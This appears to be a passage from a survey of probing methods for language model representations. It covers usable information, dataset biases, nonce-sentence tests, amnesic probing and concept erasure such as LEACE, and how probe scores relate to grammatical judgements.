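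The experiments in the 2020 paper show how far real probes are from ideal ones. They compared a multilingual BERT with fastText's context-free vectors in eleven languages. For English parts of speech, the probe's remaining uncertainty was 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. But BERT gave lower uncertainty in only five of the eleven languages, and in Turkish its uncertainty was 0.13 bits higher. With ideal probes it could never be higher, since a vector that identifies the sentence and the position also identifies the word. As the paper acknowledges, the deficits come from training imperfect probes on limited data. It ends by calling for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

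In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) concede that their earlier analysis did not properly account for finite data. They replace the ideal observer with one who has seen a fixed number of labelled examples, and measure how much the vectors reduce that observer's loss. This quantity can be negative. With very few examples of English dependency labels, probes using vectors from BERT and similar models overfitted and made worse predictions than label frequencies alone, while fastText's vectors still improved predictions.

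### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, place the limit on the observer's methods rather than on the data. They start from a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, a set of functions that turn an input into probabilities for each label. The set of all linear classifiers is an example. The uncertainty about a label $Y$ given an input $X$ is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can approach:

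$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big]$$

Usable information is the amount by which the input lowers this loss, where $\varnothing$ stands for no input:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

The definition requires that members of the family be able to ignore their input, so usable information is never negative. If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

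Usable information can be lower than mutual information. Suppose two independent numbers are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a label is "yes" when they differ. The numbers determine the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But under log loss, a linear classifier that sees the two numbers can do no better than guess, so the information usable by linear classifiers is zero. Adding the product of the numbers as a third input can't increase the mutual information, because the product is a function of the other two. But it lets a linear classifier separate the two labels perfectly, which raises the usable information to 1 bit.

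Computation can therefore create usable information, which isn't subject to the data-processing inequality. This is the best reply to the argument against probing. BERT can't add to what a sentence reveals about its grammar, but it can make that information usable by a simple classifier, and how well it does so depends on its training. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) applies a similar idea to datasets, measuring the structure that an observer with limited computation can extract from them.

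Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is very hard to estimate for long vectors. Xu and colleagues proved that, for families of limited complexity, the error of an estimate from a sample has a known bound, which typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. Hewitt and colleagues point out that an ordinary probe's cross-entropy on test data already estimates $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$, with the chosen type of probe as the family $\mathcal V$.

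### Conditional probing

Hewitt and colleagues use this framework to correct a flaw in the usual comparison with a lexical baseline. A representation might encode parts of speech only for words whose tag isn't clear from the word itself, such as "met" or "record". It would then contain exactly the information that the baseline lacks. But such words are fairly rare, so a probe on this representation would score below the baseline, and anyone who subtracted one score from the other would wrongly conclude that the representation adds nothing.

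Conditional probing avoids this by giving the baseline vector $B$ to both probes. One receives $B$ joined to the representation $\phi(X)$, and the other receives $B$ joined to a vector of zeros. With cross-entropy as the measure, the difference between their losses estimates the conditional usable information:

$$I_{\mathcal V}\big(\phi(X)\to Y\mid B\big)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}\big(Y\mid B,\phi(X)\big)$$

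The representation gets no credit for repeating what is in $B$, and loses nothing for leaving it out.

The researchers applied conditional probing to the disputed comparison of ELMo's layers, using linear probes and the context-free layer as the baseline. On detailed part-of-speech tags, subtracting the baseline's result gave 0.20 bits for layer 1 and 0.16 for layer 2, while conditional probing gave 0.21 and 0.20. Most of layer 1's lead therefore came from information that the context-free layer already had, much as Hewitt and Liang had suspected. On the labels of dependency links, layer 1 still led clearly, by 1.00 bits to 0.87.

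The correction also changed the results for RoBERTa, a model with BERT's design and a revised training procedure. Simple subtraction indicated that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the information that fades is already available from the word alone, while the information that depends on context persists much deeper. For named entities and sentiment, the two methods led to the same conclusions.

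### What the experimenter still has to choose

Code length and usable information are complementary. Usable information does not depend on how many examples it takes to find the best probe in a family. If encoders A and B in the invented example both level off at 0.2 bits per tag, they have the same usable information, even though B's code is more than 50% longer than A's. Code length reflects that difference, but the experimenter has to make more decisions to measure it.

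| Measure | What it quantifies | What the experimenter chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Online code length | Bits to send these labels while learning the probe from them | Probe, training procedure, block sizes, amount of data |
| Variational code length | Bits to send the probe's weights and then the labels | Probe, prior distribution over weights, amount of data |
| Surplus description length | Cost of learning until the loss reaches a target | Probe, training procedure, target loss |
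| Mutual information | Drop in an ideal observer's uncertainty | Nothing in the definition, but a probe for any estimate |
| Usable information | Drop in the lowest loss that a family can approach | Family |
| Conditional usable information | What the representation adds to a baseline, for that family | Family and baseline |

Hewitt and colleagues regard the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about how the representation is organised, and deliberately don't recommend a particular family. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) argue that the family should match a component of the model under study, because the probe then measures how much that component could extract. They built a probe structured like an attention head, the part of a transformer that combines vectors from different words, and trained it to predict whole dependency trees.

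They estimated that an English sentence contains on average 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The probe extracted up to 28.0 of those bits from BERT, but could not do the same with an untrained network of the same design. When they restricted the probe to scores that were the same in both directions between two words, it extracted at most 23 bits, a five-bit difference due solely to the choice of probe family.

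## Biases in the datasets used for probing

Control tasks and random encoders test how much a probe can learn without help from pretraining, but they don't test whether the dataset also inflates its score. If most test items repeat words from the training data, or if one label is far more common than the rest, a probe can score well while extracting very little from the vectors.

Ray Choudhury, Bhutani and Augenstein (2021), in *Can Edge Probing Tests Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?*, ran into this problem while studying fine-tuning. They expected that fine-tuning BERT on question answering would make it easier to extract who did what to whom, which words are names and what each pronoun refers to, because a system that answers questions about a text should benefit from knowing these things.

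### Fine-tuning on question answering

They fine-tuned the smaller BERT on four question-answering datasets, one at a time, then removed the question-answering layers, froze the encoder and trained linear edge probes on OntoNotes. They also fine-tuned two copies with random noun phrases in place of the right answers, which should damage the encoder. The probing scores below are micro-F1, which equals accuracy on these tasks.

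| Fine-tuning data | Question-answering score | Semantic roles | Coreference | Part of speech | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 81.1 | 81.2 | 96.1 | 93.0 |
| SQuAD | 81.9 | 79.9 | 81.2 | 95.3 | 92.4 |
| ReCoRD | 57.0 | 79.7 | 80.9 | 95.8 | 93.4 |
| MultiRC | 63.7 | 80.7 | 82.3 | 95.8 | 93.5 |
| HotpotQA | 77.0 | 77.7 | 80.2 | 94.3 | 90.9 |
| SQuAD, random answers | 7.4 | 74.8 | 78.9 | 91.7 | 86.8 |
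| HotpotQA, random answers | 12.5 | 74.0 | 79.5 | 92.0 | 86.2 |

Fine-tuning on real answers changed most probing scores by less than two points, and lowered scores more often than it raised them. Fine-tuning on random answers ruined question-answering performance but lowered the coreference score by only about two points. In 2020, Merchant and colleagues had concluded from similar results that fine-tuning leaves a model's linguistic knowledge unchanged.

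Alternatively, the questions may not require this knowledge. A model can often answer a "where" question by finding the sentence most like the question and picking the place name in it. Ray Choudhury and colleagues therefore turned to Quoref, a dataset whose questions are meant to require coreference. One passage introduces a hitman called Frankie Bono and later mentions that "he" goes to buy a revolver. The question asks for the first name of the person who buys it.

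On Quoref, a fully fine-tuned BERT scored an F1 of 69.5, while a frozen BERT with only its output layer trained scored 10.2. Yet the coreference probe scored 83.1 on the fine-tuned encoder and 81.7 on the frozen one. The frozen encoder is unmodified BERT, for which the paper also reports a probe score of 81.2, and its score varied by about 1.7 points between runs.

The gap on Quoref is weaker evidence of learned coreference than it looks. Freezing the encoder cut performance by 50 to 70% on every question-answering dataset, so the frozen model's general inability to find answers must account for much of the gap. When the researchers replaced all the pronouns in the passages with random strings, the fine-tuned model could still answer 55% of the questions. They then removed every question that either model could answer this way or that a simple rule could answer. The fine-tuned model still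 led on the rest, by 38.4 to 6.8. It probably learned something about coreference, but these scores can't show how much.

### What a lookup rule can score

To find out why the probing scores hardly moved, Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested a rule that uses no vectors. If a test item also appears in the training data, the rule copies its training label. Otherwise, it picks a label at random, weighted by how often each label occurs in training.

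| | Semantic roles | Coreference | Part of speech | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup rule | 44.5 | 78.1 | 88.7 | 73.3 |
| Probe on BERT | 81.1 | 81.2 | 96.1 | 93.1 |

On parts of speech, the lookup rule does about as well as the lexical baselines in the original edge probing experiments. On coreference, its high score has little to do with memorisation. In the test set, 78.33% of the pairs are not coreferent, so a program that always answers "not coreferent" beats the rule, and BERT's probe is only about three points ahead of it.

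Ray Choudhury and colleagues didn't run a control task for coreference. They argue that it would just swap the two labels. But Hewitt and Liang's method assigns labels at random, and a researcher could apply it to pairs of words.

The lookup rule also divides the test items into easy ones, which it gets right, and hard ones, which it gets wrong. For named entities, the most damaged encoder lost 4.8 points on the easy items and 12.5 on the hard ones. For parts of speech, the losses were 4.0 and 12.3. Because most of the test items are easy, the overall score understates the damage.

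This division revealed nothing useful about coreference, so the researchers split those pairs by label instead. Compared with unmodified BERT, the best encoder, which they had fine-tuned on Quoref, gained 13.27 points on coreferent pairs and lost 1.22 on the others. Weighting the two changes by the share of each label gives the overall gain:

$$0.7833\times(-1.22)+0.2167\times 13.27\approx 1.92$$

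A large improvement on about a fifth of the pairs raises the overall score by less than two points. Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning improved the encoding of coreference and that the label imbalance hid the improvement.

However, a probe that simply labeled more pairs "coreferent" would also gain on coreferent pairs and lose on the others. The probe uses this label when it assigns coreference a probability above one half. If its probabilities are accurate, lowering that threshold can't raise accuracy, because pairs just below one half are more often unrelated than coreferent. Per 1,000 test pairs, the Quoref encoder's probe correctly linked about 29 more coreferent pairs and wrongly linked about 10 more unrelated ones. A lower threshold could explain this net gain only if the original probe's probabilities of coreference had been too low.

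The probe may well have been biased toward answering "not coreferent". Its accuracy and macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) together imply that it found only about a fifth of the coreferent pairs. Its macro-F1 also varied by about eight points between runs, so some runs may hardly have learned to answer "coreferent" at all. Fine-tuning on Quoref raised macro-F1 from 59.3 to 68.0, but macro-F1 also depends on the threshold for answering "coreferent". Comparing the two probes over the whole range of thresholds would settle the matter.

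### Testing on harder items

*Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) looked for repeated items in 17 probing datasets. By their count, copying training labels could solve 90 to 98% of the items in three part-of-speech datasets, 37% in OntoNotes coreference, and 3 to 7% in relations and proto-roles. The part-of-speech figures are hard to reconcile with the lookup rule's earlier score of 88.7%, so the ranking of the tasks is more reliable than the exact percentages.

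Ray Choudhury and Kalra then removed these items from the test sets and compared pretrained encoders with randomly initialised ones. On OntoNotes parts of speech, a linear probe's accuracy fell by 15% of its original value with BERT and by 72% with the random encoder. The random encoder had the larger drop in 11 of the 17 datasets. The difference was much smaller for semantic roles, where accuracy fell by 7% with BERT and 13% with the random encoder.

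Repeated items in the datasets offer a simpler explanation for the strong performance of random encoders in earlier experiments. Random encoders preserve word identity, which helps a probe classify these items correctly. Voita and Titov used code length to distinguish trained encoders from random ones, but on some tasks an ordinary probe can distinguish them once the repeated items are removed.

Other researchers have made the training data easier as well as the test data harder. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021), in *Test Harder than You Train*, trained a part-of-speech probe only on words with their most frequent tag and tested it only on words with a different one. Depending on the BERT layer, accuracy was 23 to 42 points lower than in the standard set-up, which uses all the words. When the probe was trained on all the words but tested on the same hard ones, accuracy was 11 to 35 points lower than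 in the standard set-up.

These two results differ because of the training data, not necessarily because the vectors lack information. If the most frequent tag is right for every training example, the probe can fit the data without using context, even if the vectors encode it. The second result therefore better indicates what a probe can extract about unusual tags.

The distance between linked words had an even larger effect. When Kunz and Kuhlmann trained a probe to label dependency links between adjacent words only, it correctly labelled at most 46% of links between words more than four positions apart. When trained on all links, it reached 85% on the same test. Sentence length mattered much less. For parts of speech, training on short sentences instead of all sentences lowered accuracy on long ones by at most three points.

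Structural probes, which recover parse trees from the distances between vectors, may have a similar bias. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that the probes' training data consist largely of links between adjacent words. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probes tend to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys". This skew is one plausible cause, though they also say the models may encode syntax imperfectly, or in a way that a linear probe can't recover.

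### Syntax without familiar words

The words in a normal sentence reveal much of its structure. Anyone who sees "chef", "cooked" and "soup" can guess which is the subject and which is the object without knowing their order. A syntactic probe could also use these associations between words and their roles.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested syntactic probes on sentences inspired by Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", which combines English grammar with invented words. They took test sentences from the English Web Treebank and replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words wherever they had one of the right grammatical form. The invented words had regular English endings, and the correct parse trees stayed the same. They trained probes for the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa on normal sentences, then tested them on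 both the normal and the altered sentences.

With a probe trained as a parser, the share of correct links fell by 15.4 points on average across the three models. BERT still beat a baseline of context-free word vectors and word positions by 20.4 points. The structural probe, scored by the correlation between predicted and true distances in the tree, gave less favourable results. One baseline predicts a typical tree for the sentence's length, without using the words. BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 of a baseline that links every word to the next.

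Guessing a typical tree is a strong baseline because the task leaves out the direction and label of each link. Without these, a five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees, and some are much more common than others.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that probes on normal text don't isolate syntax, but not that BERT lacks it. They would have preferred to train the probes on invented words as well, but didn't have enough of them.

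We should also expect lower scores because the researchers used only the first piece's vector when a model split a word into pieces. Models probably split invented words more often, and the ending that marks a word as a plural or a verb would then fall in a later piece. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so its vector for the first piece can't contain that ending, which may help explain why it did worst.

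Replacing words with other real words avoids most of this problem. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) does this in Arabic, English, French, German and Russian, using only replacements that appear elsewhere in the same grammatical context. The resulting sentences are nonsensical but mostly grammatical, and annotators judged 78% of the English ones grammatical. Probes trained on normal text to predict directed, labelled trees did worse on these sentences. The share of words with both the correct parent and the correct label fell by 3.1 to 8.3 points for a multilingual BERT and 6.0 to 13.5 points for a multilingual GPT, with the largest drops in Arabic.

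In English, the multilingual BERT's score fell by 4.1 points, from 67.9. The models and probes differ from those in the Jabberwocky experiment, so the drops aren't directly comparable. Still, the results suggest that unfamiliar spellings caused part of the Jabberwocky drop, and that these probes get most of their score without help from plausible combinations of words. This fits Diego-Simón and colleagues' finding that the predictability of words has little effect on structural probes. Such tests are not yet routine, and Someya and colleagues acknowledge that semantic cues may have influenced their results on BERT.

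### Moving to a new corpus

Training and test examples usually come from the same corpus, so they share its topics, sources and labelling habits. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) tested probes on different corpora from those used for training. The probes predicted the proficiency of language learners from their essays, using vectors from seven models with 0.3 to 8 billion parameters. The dataset contained 6,049 essays from nine corpora in seven languages.

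The researchers measured agreement with the human ratings on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, penalising large errors more than small ones. When all nine corpora contributed to both training and test data, the probes averaged 0.587. When the researchers left one corpus out of training and tested on it, the average fell to 0.379. A baseline that used only essay length, average sentence length and average word length scored 0.446 in the first setting and 0.336 in the second. The probes' lead over this baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

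The corpora differ in their mix of proficiency levels. In the Italian corpus, only 2 of the 806 essays are above the lower intermediate level, while in one of the English corpora, only 1 of 488 is below it. A probe that identifies the corpus from its language or topic can therefore rule out several levels without assessing the writing.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that probes have not found a general representation of proficiency. The evidence supports this, but doesn't show that the models lack one. Five of the nine corpora are the only ones in their language, so holding out one of these tests the probe on a new language as well as a new topic. The ratings also come from different procedures, including comparisons between pairs of essays and the level of the learner's course. Even a perfect representation of proficiency couldn't predict the differences these procedures create.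 The baseline's score drops from 0.446 to 0.336, which suggests that the new corpora are harder for any method.

### Checks for a probing dataset

Anyone who reports a probing score should also report the scores from always predicting the most common label and from using a lookup rule. Both baselines are quick to compute and need no encoder. If the lookup rule does well, the probe's score on the items the rule gets wrong is more informative than its overall score, provided there are enough of those items. If one label dominates, researchers should also report accuracy for each label and a measure that doesn't depend on the classification threshold.

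Tests of claims about syntax should include nonsensical sentences, preferably made of real words, and report results for distant words separately. If a property is supposed to be general, at least one test corpus should come from a source not used in training. Simple baselines should be trained and tested on the same corpora as the representation, because otherwise a harder test set looks like a failure of the representation.

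These checks are still needed with a more sophisticated measure such as code length. Repeated items and dominant labels make the labels easier to predict, which shortens the code whether or not the encoder has learned anything.

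## Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A good probe with a clean dataset can extract a property from a model's vectors even if the model's task didn't require it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training encoders on data where one property could not help with the task.

### Properties that the training task did not need

They trained encoders on natural language inference, using only the MNLI pairs in which the main verbs of the premise and the hypothesis were both in the past tense. This left about 70,000 of the 393,000 training pairs. Since tense was the same in every pair, it could not help an encoder choose between the labels. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on an equally large sample of MNLI in which tense varied. They did the same for singular subjects and singular objects, then froze the encoders and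 probed them with sentences in which the property being tested varied.

The table shows probe accuracy for a recurrent network that averages its vectors over the sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | GloVe vectors: property varied | GloVe vectors: property constant | Random vectors: property varied | Random vectors: property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
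| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Holding the property constant made almost no difference. Most of the information came from the GloVe vectors the encoders started with, and nothing in training penalized keeping it. The control is slightly imperfect because the automatic tense labels matched the probing dataset's only 89% of the time, so some present-tense pairs were probably included by mistake.

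A second experiment used artificial data without this problem. The "sentences" were strings of the letters a and b, and a hypothesis followed from a premise if both began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c at a random position in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Encoders with smaller vectors solved the task about as well but encoded less about the c, which suggests that encoders store irrelevant information when they have spare capacity.

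These results show that a property can be extractable without being useful. They don't show that the syntax in BERT's vectors is useless for its predictions, and grammar plausibly helps with predicting missing words. Testing this requires changing the vectors and measuring the effect on the predictions.

### Deleting a property from the vectors

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed to delete a property from a model's vectors and measure how much worse the model then does its job. They deleted it with iterative nullspace projection, a method that *Null It Out* (2020) had introduced for removing attributes such as gender from word vectors. It works as follows:

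1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Remove from every vector the part that this classifier relies on.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, remove the part that it relies on, and continue until a new classifier does hardly better than always giving the most common label.

For a classifier with a single weight vector $w$, step 2 is the projection that Acevedo and colleagues used to remove centroids, with $w$ in place of the centroid:

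$$h' = h-\frac{w\cdot h}{|w|^2}\,w$$

If $h=(3,1)$ and $w=(1,1)$, then $w\cdot h=4$ and $|w|^2=2$, so $h'=(3,1)-2\,(1,1)=(1,-1)$. The classifier now computes $w\cdot h'=0$, and it gets zero for every other projected vector too, so it can't tell them apart. A classifier with several labels has one weight vector per label, collected in a matrix $W$, and the projection removes all of their directions at once:

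$$P_{W}=I-W^{\top}(WW^{\top})^{+}W$$

The symbol $+$ denotes a pseudo-inverse, which works even if some weight vectors are linearly dependent. One round is seldom enough, because other directions usually capture part of the same property. The full operation is the product of the projections from all rounds, $P=P_{W_m}\cdots P_{W_1}P_{W_0}$.

Elazar and colleagues applied this method to the last layer of the smaller BERT and passed the projected vectors to its word-prediction layer. Removing any directions might harm the predictions, so as a control they removed the same number of random directions. If the random removal did as much damage, they did not count the result as evidence that BERT uses the property.

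The test had two versions. In the first, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy before any deletion was 94%. In the second, a blank replaced the word, as in pretraining, and accuracy before any deletion was about 57%. The table shows word-prediction accuracy after each deletion.

| Deleted property | Probe accuracy before deletion (word visible) | Visible: property deleted | Visible: random directions | Hidden: property deleted | Hidden: random directions |
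|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can extract from the last layer but the model does not need there. A probe could tell whether a word started a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for always guessing the most common label. Yet deleting that information slightly improved the model's predictions when the word was visible and barely worsened them when it was hidden. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needs them by the last one. This is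 supported by their finding that, when the word was hidden, deleting the information from the middle layers did more harm than deleting it from the last.

Parts of speech also look important by this test. The result for dependency labels is much weaker than the drop to 7% suggests, because the method removed 738 directions from vectors of 768 numbers, and removing the same number of random directions did nearly as much damage. When the word was hidden, the two removals had exactly the same effect, which by the researchers' own rule is no evidence that the model uses dependency labels.

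They also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage that deletion caused. That comparison covers only six properties, and the method removed many more directions for some properties than for others, so the phrase-boundary result supports their conclusion better.

Accuracy dropped mostly on function words. When the word was hidden, deleting coarse part-of-speech information lowered accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on determiners from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In the examples the researchers inspected, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final".

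Deletion also showed that the BERT layer with the best probe score need not be the layer where the information matters most. For hidden words, deleting coarse part-of-speech information did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, but a probe could extract it accurately only towards the end of the network.

### What else a deletion removes

This method depends on the classifier using only the property in question. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that it often will not, even when the property has its own features that predict it perfectly. A classifier trained to maximize the margin between two classes depends mostly on the examples nearest the boundary. If an unrelated feature correlates with the property in those examples, giving it some weight widens the margin, so the classifier uses it.

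A small invented example shows the consequence. Suppose each vector has two numbers. The model's answer is "yes" if the first is positive, and the second encodes a grammatical property that the model ignores. The two are correlated in the training data, so the probe learns the weights $w=(1,2)$ when it should have learned $(0,1)$. Now take two words that differ only in the property:

| | Before projection | Model's answer | After projection | Model's answer |
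|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word A | (1, 3) | yes | (−0.4, 0.2) | no |
| Word B | (1, −3) | yes | (2, −1) | yes |

Because the deletion changed the answer for word A, a researcher would conclude that the model had used the property. The projection also mixed the two features, so the model's answers now depend on a property they did not depend on before. Kumar and colleagues say amnesic probing has this flaw. They add that each further round shrinks the vectors, so enough rounds can destroy all the information in them.

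Random directions are a poor control for this because they don't tend to line up with features that correlate with the property. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues attached the correct labels to the damaged vectors and retrained the output layer. For coarse parts of speech, accuracy rose to 97.3%, higher than before the deletion. This shows that the labels were enough to make up for the loss, but the researchers acknowledge that the deletion may have removed other information too.

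Later methods remove far less. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) replaced the repeated classifiers with mean projection, which computes the average vector of each class and removes the directions in which the averages differ. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that makes it impossible for any linear classifier to do better than one that ignores the vectors, while changing the vectors as little as possible. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes its formula as

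$$h'=h-\Sigma^{1/2}P\,\Sigma^{+1/2}(h-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average vector and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the vectors vary together. The formula first rescales the vectors so that all directions vary equally and independently. $P$ then picks out the directions that covary with the labels, and the last step reverses the scaling and subtracts the result. For a property with two values, this removes one direction.

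Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the BERT experiment with all three methods in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. The table shows word-prediction accuracy with the word visible, which starts at 94.1%.

| Method | Dependency labels | Detailed part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative projection | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
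| Same number of random directions | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| Same number of random directions | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| Same number of random directions | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

In this rerun, iterative projection had to remove 765 directions to delete detailed part-of-speech information, and removing that many random directions hurt accuracy more. LEACE had to remove only 45, which still lowered accuracy by 23 points, while removing random directions had no noticeable effect. The evidence therefore still supports the claim that BERT's predictions depend on parts of speech, and it is now more convincing for dependency labels too. But the effects are a fraction of their original size, and most of the collapse in accuracy in the first study probably came from removing other information along with the targeted property.

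A better method does not remove the objection about correlated features, however. If nouns tend to be rarer than determiners, a linear classifier could use word frequency to guess the part of speech, so a method that blocks every linear classifier must also remove some frequency information. Word identity is even harder to separate from part of speech. LEACE lowered accuracy on determiners from 88% to 21% but left accuracy on nouns almost unchanged. This may mean that BERT relies on parts of speech mainly for function words, as Elazar and colleagues concluded. It may instead reflect the loss of word identity, because a few words like "the" and "a" make up most determiners, and the direction that separates determiners from other words may be much the same as the direction that identifies "the".

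All three methods also block only linear classifiers, but a network's layers are nonlinear. When Elazar and colleagues deleted coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on the later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points, because those layers had recovered most of the deleted information. *Shielded Representations* (2023) describes a method that uses the gradients of a neural-network probe instead of the weights of a linear one, which is a step towards blocking nonlinear classifiers too.

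### Probe scores and grammatical behaviour

Another approach compares models instead of changing their vectors. If the syntax that a probe can extract also guides a model's output, models with better probe scores might make better grammatical choices. The usual measure of those choices is BLiMP, a benchmark of English minimal pairs such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence, so it doesn't have to answer questions about grammar. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, which cover phenomena such as agreement and ellipsis.

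Agarwal and colleagues computed BLiMP accuracy for 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three syntactic probes on each: the structural probe, a variant of it that can only rotate and stretch the vectors, and a probe that picks out the word each word depends on. They then fitted a straight line through the 32 models, with the probe's score on BLiMP's acceptable sentences as the predictor:

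$$\text{BLiMP accuracy}=\beta_0+\beta_1\times\text{probe score}$$

For the structural probe, the slope $\beta_1$ was 0.133, so a model with a probe score ten points higher had BLiMP accuracy 1.3 points higher on average. This was not statistically significant (p = 0.117). The rotating variant gave a similar result (0.127, p = 0.157), and the slope for the third probe was zero.

Of the 13 phenomena, only anaphor agreement, as in the example with the cats, was significantly related to any of the syntactic probes. Agarwal and colleagues distrust even that result because of a control probe they had trained to predict how similar the GloVe vectors of two words are. The control task involves no syntax, since both words in each pair have the same part of speech. Yet the control significantly predicted how well models handle irregular forms such as "broke" and "broken" (p = 0.009), so one significant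 result for a syntactic probe is weak evidence that syntax is responsible.

The null result over 32 models rules out using a probe score as a stand-in for a grammatical test, which would take a very high correlation, but it does not establish that the two are unrelated. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.07 to 0.57, which is compatible with no relation or a fairly strong one. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of this size would fail to detect it about six times in ten. The models are also not independent, since they include four sizes of GPT-2 and four of Pythia, so the real uncertainty is larger. The zero slope for the third probe is more informative, but its interval still extends to about 0.35 in both directions.

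There is also reason to expect a weak relation between parse scores and minimal-pair accuracy even if every model uses its syntax. A parse score averages over all the links in a sentence, while a minimal pair usually depends on one. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", a model that links "aggravate" to "prints" can choose the correct verb form even if it links the other words incorrectly.

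Agarwal and colleagues tested this directly on four difficult sets, two on subject-verb agreement and two on questions such as those with "what". For each sentence, they checked whether the structural probe recovered the decisive link and whether the model chose the right sentence. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes disagreed in 40 to 60% of cases for most models. Two unrelated outcomes that each succeed half the time would disagree in 50% of cases. This is stronger evidence against the probe than the regression is, because it compares thousands of sentences within each model. However, the models could still be using the link in a form that this probe can't read.

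### Probing for grammaticality itself

In 2026, two studies had more success linking vectors to grammatical judgements by training probes to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, rather than to predict parse trees.

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring tokens. They trained a linear probe to separate the originals from the damaged copies using the vector of the last token, usually a full stop. They then tested the probe on benchmarks with much subtler errors. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probe chose the right sentence in about 84% of BLiMP pairs, compared with 78% for the model's own probabilities, adjusted for sentence length. With OLMo 3 7B, both methods scored about 80%.

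The probe had a bigger advantage on single sentences. Sentence probabilities depend heavily on how common the words are and how plausible the event is, so they are hard to compare between unrelated sentences. CoLA is a collection of sentences that linguists have judged acceptable or unacceptable. The Llama probe scored a random acceptable sentence above a random unacceptable one about 81% of the time, compared with about 69% for the model's probabilities. The probabilities did better than the probe on pairs that differ only in plausibility, such as an actor winning an award or a battle. The probe also worked in other languages without further training, though it did worse than the probabilities on Dutch minimal pairs in all four models tested.

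Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models, from 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They averaged the vectors of grammatical sentences, averaged those of ungrammatical ones, and subtracted:

$$\theta=\mu_{\text{grammatical}}-\mu_{\text{ungrammatical}}$$

Once the vectors are centred, the probe classifies a sentence as grammatical if $\theta\cdot h$ is positive. It was trained on examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested on BLiMP. It beat a probe trained on shuffled labels by at least five points on 13% of the BLiMP sets for the smallest model and 94% for the largest. Its accuracy was often modest, averaging about 67% on English for five of the strongest models. Still, a single direction that carries over from one kind of error to another is unlikely to reflect the wording of particular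 test sentences.

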